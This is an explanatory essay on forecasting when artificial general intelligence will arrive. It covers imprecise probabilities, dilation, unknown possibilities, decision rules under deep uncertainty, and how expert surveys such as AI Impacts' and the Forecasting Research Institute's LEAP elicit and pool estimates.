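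A set of probabilities does fit these choices. Suppose red has a probability of 1/3, blue has any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow makes up the rest. Suppose also that a person judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning. That is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the person chooses red. It is 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue", so the person then chooses "not red".

Some economists explain the choices without assuming that people hold a set of probabilities. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggested in 2009 that people suspect that whoever offers a bet has an advantage, as that person often would outside a laboratory. In a bet on AI the suspicion would be reasonable, since the person offering it might work for a company building AI. Some experiments have also found the pattern of choices to be less common than its fame suggests.

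### What "between 5% and 40%" means

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a credence "between 5% and 40%". She may have a single credence that she can't identify precisely, and more careful questioning would then narrow the range. Or she may think that her evidence doesn't support any single number, in which case questioning her wouldn't narrow it. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on this distinction. She might also be reporting the spread of opinion among her colleagues, so anyone who plans to use the range should ask her how she arrived at it.

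*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives an example of evidence that doesn't seem to support any number. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. What is the probability that the next object is toothpaste? There are no statistics about such bags and no symmetry to go by. The philosopher James Joyce calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and the evidence here is very unspecific.

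Joyce pictures a person's belief as a committee. Each member has an exact credence for every claim, and together the members hold all the views that the evidence allows. The person believes whatever the whole committee agrees on, which the ranges alone don't always show. Our forecaster might say 5–40% for AGI by 2035 and 15–60% for AGI by 2045. The ranges overlap, but every member considers AGI by 2045 more probable than AGI by 2035, so she does too.

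A range also changes how the forecaster bets. De Finetti made Mr B name one price at which he would take either side. A ticket might pay $100 if AGI arrives by 2035. With a range of 5–40%, she would buy it for less than $5 and sell it for more than $40. At prices in between she may refuse to trade, because she is undecided rather than indifferent. If she valued the ticket at exactly $20, she would prefer $21 in cash, but with a range she may be as undecided about $21 as she was about $20.

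Exact numbers can also produce a range. Suppose general AI by some date requires both cheaper chips and better memory, and a forecaster gives the first a 70% probability and the second 60%. If she doesn't know how the two are connected, the probability of getting both is at least 70% + 60% − 100% = 30% and at most 60%. She would get 42% only by assuming that they are independent.

### Refusing a sure gain

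Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. In his argument, someone announces two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow", then offers bet A and immediately afterward bet B.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

For someone with a single credence p in H, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and is worth taking if p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars and is worth taking if p is above 40%. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so this person never has reason to refuse both bets. But someone with a credence of 10–80% could refuse bet A because H might be 80% probable, then refuse bet B because H might be only 10% probable, and so miss the $5 that taking both bets guarantees.

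Other payoffs have the same effect on other ranges. If a dealer offers our forecaster $25 for a ticket on AGI by 2035 and then offers to sell her an identical one for $15, she may refuse both trades because both prices fall between 5% and 40% of the $100 payout. Together, the trades would earn her $10 whatever happens. A foundation might similarly reject a project that is useful only if AGI comes early, because the probability of that might be just 5%, and then reject one that is useful only if AGI comes late, because the probability of early AGI might be 40%. If the two projects together would bring a net benefit in either case, rejecting both is a mistake.

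Defenders of ranges need a decision rule that avoids this, and Elga rejects the ones he can think of. If people act on the midpoint of the range, someone with 10–80% values a ticket that could pay $100 at exactly $45. But if their evidence can fix a price that precisely, they had no reason to object to a single credence of 45%. Another rule narrows the range to 60–80% once the person refuses bet A, so that they will accept bet B. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain, though their choice of coat is no evidence about the weather. Under a third rule, the person plans to accept bet B if they refuse bet A. Elga objects that bet B offers the same money whether or not they refused bet A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

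Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a particular bet, and Seidenfeld answered in 1984 that "cowards may be rational". In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele likewise consider Elga's assumptions too strong and defend rules that permit refusing both bets.

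Other critics found a rule that avoids the loss. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) works through it for a person with a credence of 10–80% who judges each option by its lowest expected value. This person would refuse bet B alone, because at 10% its expected value is −$7.50. But after accepting bet A, they would accept bet B too, because the two together guarantee $5, while bet A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If they foresee this, they are choosing between both bets and neither from the start, so they take both. Elga conceded the point. Mahtani doubts that it rescues imprecise credences, because she thinks that people who have them bet unpredictably and so can't foresee what they will do when offered bet B.

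Joyce's case for ranges is about evidence, so it doesn't depend on finding a perfect betting rule. He had argued in 1999 that we can't tell whether a choice reveals a preference without knowing more about the person's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who can't compare two goods, such as two very different careers, also run into problems when they make a series of choices. Few people would conclude from this that all goods must be comparable.

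Elga's argument is a good reason to consider related decisions together. It gives weaker support to the claim that someone who has just seen a jellyfish come out of a bag must have an exact credence that the next item will be toothpaste, even if, as Elga allows, that credence can differ between rational people.

### When evidence widens a range

More evidence can make a range wider, which is called dilation. Suppose a forecaster gives a laboratory a 20% chance of reaching some milestone this year, based on its record, then hears that it has postponed a conference talk. If laboratories usually postpone talks to hide a breakthrough, the news might have a likelihood ratio of 4. If they usually do it because they are in trouble, the ratio might be one half. Her prior odds are 1 to 4, so the first ratio gives 50% and the second gives 11%. If she has no idea which is right, her 20% becomes 11–50%.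 Her estimate would have widened even if the talk had gone ahead, because she wouldn't have known how to interpret that either.

The philosopher Roger White devised a more extreme case in 2010. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other. The true statement goes on the heads side, and paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin then lands with the claim facing up, so it shows heads exactly if the claim is true. Your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim, which is the whole range from 0 to 100%. You would have ended with the same range if the negation had come up.

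White objects that if you know you will have this range after the toss, you should have it already. But each member of Joyce's committee still follows the rule that today's credence is the average of tomorrow's possible credences. A member who gives the claim 90% will move to 90% for heads if the claim comes up and to 10% if its negation does, which averages 50%. The members disagree only about what each result would mean. *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that, under a much broader class of theories, people can rationally become less opinionated as they gather evidence, so the problem is not unique to imprecise credences.

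Because of dilation, the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence supports it. The postponed talk gave the forecaster more information but widened the range. Similarly, two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave someone with a wider range than no witnesses would.

Forecasters should also avoid starting with too wide a range. A range of 0–100% stays the same after any evidence short of proof, because updating leaves 0% and 100% unchanged and the probabilities between them still fill the whole range. Someone who expresses complete ignorance this way therefore can't learn from such evidence. By contrast, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves a range of 5–40% to about 14–67%.

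### One number and its resilience

The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a way to keep a single credence and still distinguish the tested coin from the untested one. He used resiliency, his term for how well a credence holds up against new evidence. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of the untested coin equally probable. If the first toss lands heads, their credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. If they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, another heads would raise it only to 50.5%.

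A forecaster can report resilience by saying how far she expects a piece of evidence to move her estimate. The pilot test would move the outsider's 20% for the engineering project to either 43% or 11%, an average change of about 13 percentage points. Another outsider could also say 20% but expect the pilot to move their estimate by only one point, perhaps because they know such tests predict very little. An investor who can wait for the pilot has much more reason to do so if they trust the first outsider's account of the test.

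How resilient a credence is depends on the evidence. A forecaster's credence in AGI by 2035 might barely change if a model sets another benchmark record, because she expects that, but fall by half if the largest training run so far brings no improvement. Calling her credence "resilient" is therefore not very informative unless she names the evidence and the period.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience doesn't justify preferring the tested coin for a single bet. Someone who maximizes expected value should value a ticket on either coin equally. People who share Ellsberg's intuitions will see this as a defect. This defect matters less for AI forecasts, because their users often have to decide whether to act now or wait for more evidence, and they need to know the resilience to make that decision. But a forecaster can calculate resilience only if she knows what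 the evidence would mean. A range is the more honest report when she doesn't know that, as with news like the postponed talk.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far, the forecaster has known what the possibilities are. Szilard and Fermi didn't know about the problem with water until Placzek told them. Anyone forecasting their reactor in early 1939 should have allowed for such obstacles without being able to name them. The catch-all hypothesis is that the truth is something nobody has yet thought of. For general AI, this could be an obstacle or a shortcut, such as a design that nobody has tried.

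Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 30% based on the considerations she has listed, and reserves 20% for the catch-all, the possibility that something unlisted decides the matter. She can't say how likely AGI by 2035 would be in that case, so her overall probability is between 0.8 × 30% = 24% and 24% + 20% = 44%. The range is always as wide as the reserve, so reserving 40% would widen it to 18–58%.

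No rule fixes how much probability she should reserve for obstacles nobody has thought of. She could give this catch-all the same share as each listed obstacle, which is 25% if she has listed three. But if she divides "hardware" into "chips" and "electricity", the share drops to 20%, although she has learned nothing. Bayes' rule doesn't help either. To apply it, she would need to know how probable today's evidence is if the real obstacle is one nobody has thought of, and that depends on what the obstacle is. The economist G. L. S. Shackle concluded that nobody could know what probability to give this "residual hypothesis", and he proposed measuring potential surprise instead.

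*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the puzzle that new possibilities surprise people, yet people seem to learn when such surprises are more likely. A forecaster could go through 20 old forecasts in a similar field and count how often something missing from the forecast's list of possibilities decided the outcome. If it happened 4 times, she could reasonably start by reserving 20% for possibilities she hasn't listed. The count depends on which old forecasts she chooses, though, and past surprises may not show whether the next one will speed up AI development or slow it down.

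Some philosophers think that catch-alls are defective and that Bayesian theory has to change to deal with new possibilities. de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the standard theory. On this view, people who become aware of a new possibility draw finer distinctions among possibilities they already had. For example, "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035" cover everything from the beginning, and someone who hears of a new training method only divides them into more detailed cases. This view fits yes-or-no forecasts well. The forecaster has to include unknown possibilities in the number itself, and she still has to judge how much difference they make.

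DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a more radical conclusion about people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant. Because these people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to their choices, DiGiovanni argues, they should judge strategies by an "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which is too imprecise to rank one strategy above another. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument and invites critiques.

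*A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can have reasons to prefer one action over another without a clear advantage in expected value, especially once they take practical considerations into account. The forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which summarizes Elga's paper of the same name, dismisses DiGiovanni's argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. Other critics reply that nobody could be confident of tomorrow's sunrise if they had to account for every mechanism they might have missed. That comparison is a bit unfair, because people have seen many sunrises but have never seen general AI arrive.

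DiGiovanni's conclusion is hard to apply to narrower decisions because the argument concerns all the consequences of an action, including those in the far future. A company deciding whether to prepare for early AGI may care about only a few consequences over the next decade. Unawareness should widen the company's range, but not necessarily to 0–100%.

### A precaution that pays above 5%

Suppose a precaution costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100 if AGI comes early. Buying it is worthwhile on average if the probability of early AGI is above 5%. A decision-maker whose range is 8–40% should buy it, because the expected net gain is between 3 and 35. There is no need to find out whether 10% or 30% is the better estimate. With a range of 1–40%, the expected result runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 35, so whether to buy depends on where in the range the probability lies.

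To maximize expected value, the decision-maker has to choose a number between 1% and 40%, and the evidence doesn't determine which one. At the midpoint, 20.5%, the precaution is well worth buying. At the geometric mean, √(1% × 40%) or about 6.3%, it is barely worth buying. Someone who trusts the lower end wouldn't buy it.

A worst-case rule avoids this choice by judging each option by its worst expected result within the range. The expected loss could be as high as 40 without the precaution, but the cost is always 5 with it, so the precaution is worth buying under this rule. Now suppose that someone who has nothing to lose from early AGI can make an investment that costs 5 and returns 100 if AGI comes early. The expected gain at every probability is the same as for the precaution, so the threshold is again 5%. But the worst expected result of investing is a loss of 4, compared with no loss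 from not investing, so under the same rule they should not invest. A worst-case rule therefore favours insurance over speculation, which may suit a cautious government better than a venture capitalist.

A stricter version depends only on the worst possible outcome, regardless of probabilities. It would recommend the precaution even if early AGI had a probability of one in a million, when the precaution would prevent an expected loss of only 0.0001.

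Analysts who use robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, look for an option that does reasonably well across the whole range and for the conditions that would make it fail. Robust decision making is one of several methods for handling deep uncertainty. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, recommends using these methods because deep uncertainty limits how accurate anyone's predictions can be, including those of AI systems.

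Analysts who use this approach often look for new options as well. Suppose planners could spend 1 now on preparation and monitoring, and another 6 on the full precaution if they see a warning sign. Assume that the sign comes in time in 90% of the cases where AGI is early, and that they get a false alarm in 10% of the cases where it isn't. The expected cost is

1 + p × (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 100) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 + 14.8p.

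The table compares the three options. Regret is how much more an option costs than the cheapest one at the same probability.

| Option | Expected cost at 1% | At 10% | At 40% | Largest regret from 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Buy the precaution now | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Prepare and wait for a warning | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Waiting for a warning is the most robust of the three options because it is never more than 2.5 worse than the best one. But if the warning came in time in only 80% of the early cases, waiting would cost 11.3 at the upper end of the range, and buying the precaution now would be safer. The planners may therefore learn more from studying how reliable the warning is than from another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

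### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to treat AGI forecasts "as scenario-structuring tools" and to prepare for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", especially those nobody has prepared for enough. They take military planning as their example, since officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to estimate how the probability would change under different policies, because a figure of 20% alone doesn't help an official choose between those policies.

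Some investments, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other decisions depend on the date. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes there is time. For these decisions, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on developments that would prompt a reassessment, such as an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

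They acknowledge the limits of such triggers. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. In their early 2026 review, they rated the leading models well below experts on tests including FrontierMath. By September, Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. In the example above, a timely warning is useless if nobody then buys the precaution.

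Sarma and colleagues also warn that almost any spending can be justified by the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. A precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the loss it prevents is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the size of that loss. Raising the possible loss from 100 to 10,000 therefore lowers the threshold for spending 5 from 5% to 0.05%, and almost every forecaster's range lies entirely above 0.05%. Premature regulation also does harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

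Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. Calling a scenario "plausible" means judging it likely enough to prepare for. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan but not for an alien landing because they consider the landing far less likely, even though it would be at least as consequential and challenging. How they divide limited budgets between preparing for early and late AGI also depends partly on how likely they think each is.

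These judgements can be rough, however. In the precaution example, a forecaster who says 8% should make the same decision as one who says 40% and the opposite decision from one who says 1%, even though 8% is much closer to 1% than to 40%.

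## Asking experts and forecasters for their estimates

Most published estimates of when general AI will arrive come from surveys. Survey organizers have to choose respondents, word the questions, turn each person's few answers into a full forecast, and combine forecasts that disagree. Some of these choices barely affect the result, but others shift the main estimate by decades.

### Whom to ask

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years away "intelligence at adult human level" was. A quarter said more than 50. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those who voted on a similar question said more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. In 2009, researchers polled 21 people at a conference on AGI, who typically gave a 50% chance of an AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. These surveys asked different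 questions of different groups, and people who attend a conference on AGI probably already think it is a realistic goal.

Müller and Bostrom, who collected these older polls, put the same questions to four different groups in 2012 and 2013.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 |
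| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 |

The combined median is the same as the most optimistic group's. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences, so attendees knew who was asking and were much more likely to reply. Attendees received 36% of the invitations and sent 68% of the replies. If each group had counted equally, the combined date would probably have been in the late 2040s.

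AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to avoid this problem by writing to every author it can find from the leading AI conferences and journals. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found 20,066 email addresses and first ran a pilot, in which it offered payment to 1,003 people and asked another 1,003 to answer unpaid. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50. About 15% of the people it reached took part, for a total of 2,778 respondents.

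The 85% who didn't reply might have answered differently. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. The team also looked up who hadn't replied, and found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Participants from that group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other participants, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. None of the differences the team measured was large enough to move the date by decades.

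Researchers who publish AI papers are experts in AI but not in forecasting, as Grace and her colleagues acknowledge. People who work at the leading companies know more about the newest models, but they also have more reason to believe in them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

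Part of this gap may come from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the other adults said AI cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the survey can't separate what the staff have learned from what they believed when they joined.

Superforecasters have no such stake, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they were much less worried about AI than the experts. But their forecasts aren't always more conservative. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2028, the median expert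 by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

### Tasks, jobs and years

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions four times, so its surveys show how opinion changes. In 2016, 352 researchers gave a combined 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In 2022, 738 researchers gave 2060, which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* rounds to 37 years away. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date had moved up to 2047.

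The respondents' other answers changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 specific tasks, and Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. It is hard to see how machines could have come 13 years closer to doing everything but only one year closer to doing the typical task on the list. Either the list didn't cover what had changed, or the respondents understood the general question much less well than the specific ones.

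The fourth survey ran in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. It adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 2023 respondents had said 27 years, or 2050, so the expected date moved later despite another year of progress.

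Question wording has a larger effect on the estimates than any of these changes over time. The clearest case is the 2023 survey, where the estimate was 2047 for every task (HLMI) and 2116 for every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labor. The team assigned people to the two questions at random, and 1,714 answered the first and 774 the second. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't due to who happened to answer each question.

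Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have pictured employers replacing workers, although the instructions for both questions were to consider only whether machines could do the work.

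The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. (The most popular choices were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field.) They had just thought about the most difficult case, while people who got the HLMI question may have had a more typical task in mind. This seems the most natural explanation for the gap between the dates, because a date for "all occupations" is by definition the date of the last one. If this is right, the HLMI date is too early for the question as worded.

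People also give different answers depending on whether they have to name a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answer for 50% was 20 years. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. When the team combined the answers within each group, a 50% chance was 17 years away for those who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities.

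Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Respondents may treat the numbers on the form as a hint about reasonable answers. Someone with only a vague idea of when HLMI will arrive might put 50% in the middle of any list of years, and might also be reluctant to name a year more than a few decades away.

The format in which people give a probability also matters, at least when the probability is small. The survey in which the public's estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million both asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Either way, a "5%" from someone who rarely uses probabilities may just mean "very unlikely".

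This problem affects dates for HLMI less, since few people would write "1 in 2" when they mean one in a million. The early part of the forecast is more doubtful. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, but some people who wrote 10% might have written "1 in 500" on a different form.

### Asking how far the field has come

Beginning in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers about past progress rather than future dates. He asked what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports that people typically said 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, said 5%. If a field covers 10% of the distance in twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 years and 180 remain, while at 5%,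 380 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents, surveyed in the same period, gave even odds by the 2040s, so the two methods give dates more than a century apart. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests some reasons. Hanson asked only a few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own opinion. Slow subfields may also have been overrepresented. But people tend to be far too optimistic when they directly estimate when a project will be finished, and extrapolating from past progress is a common way to correct for that. If this optimism is the main reason for the gap, Hanson's dates are better.

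His method also has a problem, because the answer depends on how people measure progress. Suppose that human-level ability in some field requires a million times as much of some input as researchers had at the start, and that this input doubles every year. They will get there in about 20 years, since 2²⁰ is about a million. After 10 years they will have about 1,000 times what they started with, which is only 0.1% of what they need. Someone who extrapolates from that figure in a straight line will expect the whole project to take 10,000 years, while someone who counts doublings will think it is half done and expect it to take another ten.

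Hanson's estimate also depends on progress continuing at the same rate. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which lists his respondents, notes that only one of them had seen any acceleration, in the slowest subfield. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, by contrast, most researchers said that their area had progressed more in the second half of their time in it than in the first, though the median respondent was comparing two periods of two and a half years each.

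AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the method to Hanson's answers and to similar ones from the 2016 survey. It counts human-level AI as achieved when the median subfield reaches human level. HLMI, as the surveys define it, must be able to do every task, so its date would depend on the slowest subfield, and the same method would put it even later.

### From three answers to a curve

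A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. To compare this person with someone who answered for other years, AI Impacts fits a curve to the three answers, which gives a probability for every year. The curve is a gamma distribution, which is lopsided and has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of the answers exactly but usually not all three.

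*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and found that the fitted curve sometimes barely reflected one of the answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve gave it 99.98%. The fitting procedure minimizes squared differences in probability, so this counts as an error of only ten percentage points, even though it lowers the chance that the milestone takes longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

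Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. The raw answers are a better guide than the fitted curves to what a particular expert believes, but the fitting doesn't explain the headline dates.

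### Combining people who disagree

How the curves are combined matters more. Averaging the years people name doesn't work, because nobody can name a past year but some people name very distant ones. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose any year up to 5000, and the average year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2081, compared with a median of 2040. An average also can't include the seven people who chose "never" for the 50% mark. In the 2023 survey, the median wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was 70 years among people who named years, while the average was 784,000 years.

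For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities from all respondents' curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), this mean reaches 50% in 2047, so 2047 is not the median of respondents' individual dates.

Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. He also treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and weights them equally. His combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, whereas the headline 50% date from the same survey answers was 2047. Almost all of this difference comes from adding the question about occupations, since taking medians instead of means barely changes the 50% date for either question alone.

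He merges them because readers otherwise choose the date they like. Of seven papers he checked that cited one or both results, six mentioned only the result for tasks. His complaint is fair, but merging also has drawbacks. If many people misread the question about occupations as asking when employers will replace their workers, their mistake affects the merged date. Opinion on full automation by 2080 or 2100 is also split between probabilities close to 0% and close to 100%, so a date in the middle can describe a view that few people hold.

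Adamczewski's other proposal, that every summary should show how much the experts disagree, is easier to accept. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The charts in the survey's papers have a much narrower band around the average curve, which readers could easily mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks when more people respond, even if they disagree as much as before.

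Other methods of pooling weigh extreme answers differently. One is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose three forecasters put the probability of AGI by some date at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The simple average of the three probabilities is 20%. The table shows what happens if the most sceptical forecaster gives an even lower probability.

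| Forecasts | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 0%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |

A simple average changes little if one forecaster answers 0.1% instead of 1%, even though 0.1% means they consider AGI ten times less likely. The geometric mean is more sensitive to such differences, but a single answer of 0% can make it 0% regardless of the other answers. So many people in the AI Impacts survey answered 0% or 100% that Adamczewski had to replace the extreme answers with milder ones before he could use the geometric mean. He found that the simple average gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean with answers below 10% raised to 10% and answers above 90% lowered to 90%.

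The average is the right choice if the three forecasters rely on three rival theories, one of which is correct, and we have no idea which. Each theory then has a one-third chance of being correct, so the probability of AGI is a third of 1% plus a third of 10% plus a third of 50%, or about 20%. The average is also safer if we suspect that the sceptic says 1% out of habit, without evidence to justify such confidence.

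The geometric mean makmore sense if all three are skilled forecasters who choose their small numbers carefully. Another advantage is that it gives the same result whether we pool the forecasts before or after updating on news. If a breakthrough has a likelihood ratio of 3 for all of them, their forecasts rise to about 3%, 25% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds also triples. With the average, pooling first and then updating the 20% gives 43%, while updating first and then pooling gives 34%.

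But pooling odds, unlike averaging probabilities, can produce a forecast that doesn't add up to 100%. Suppose one person puts 50% on AGI arriving before 2035, 40% on 2035 to 2049, and 10% on later or never, and another puts 10%, 40% and 50% on the same periods. Pooling the odds separately for each period gives 25%, 40% and 25%, which add up to 90%.

Neither the average nor the geometric mean works well when forecasters have separate pieces of evidence. If two forecasters both start at 10% and each privately learns something with a likelihood ratio of 3, each will say 25%, so both methods give 25%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 twice and say 50%. This problem probably matters less for AI, where forecasters read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark results.

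If a precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 5%, estimates of 9% and 20% lead to the same decision. If the threshold were 15%, the decision would depend on the pooling method, and the planners should say which one they used and why.

### LEAP and the 23% figure

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people from the technology industry and members of the public, which also asks for the reasons behind their beliefs. Superforecasters answer the same questions for comparison. Many of the questions are about things that can be checked within a few years, such as benchmark scores. The median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to Sarma and colleagues.

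In one question, the institute asked which of several scenarios would best describe AI in 2030. AI advances most dramatically in the "rapid" scenario. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario is closest, so people had to predict what share of the panelists would choose each one in 2030. The average expert said 23% for "rapid", and the institute's report originally presented this as the probability experts gave to rapid progress.

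The blogger titotal and others objected, and the dispute continued in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The institute then corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. Imagine three panelists who all answer 23%:

- One is certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid". She gives no chance at all to "rapid" winning a majority.
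- Another thinks that the outcome will be obvious to everyone. He gives a 23% chance that all 100 will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.
- A third gives a 40% chance that 50 will choose it and a 60% chance that 5 will, since 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23.

The 23% is a probability of rapid progress only for the second panelist. The original wording would have been correct for him, and roughly right for the whole panel if everyone expected the outcome to be clear. But people disagreed in 2026 about whether AGI already existed, so there is little reason to expect unanimity in 2030. Panelists in 2030 would also be choosing the closest match, so they could choose "rapid" even if AI had fallen short of much of what the scenario describes. The probability that the whole scenario comes true should therefore be lower than the probability that the panel chooses it.

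### Reasons, rounds and weights

LEAP's written answers show how people arrive at such different numbers. In 2025, the panel was asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. Most of the sceptics either didn't mention this or dismissed it as corporate publicity. In terms of likelihood ratios, the two groups disagreed about how often a company says such things when it isn't close.

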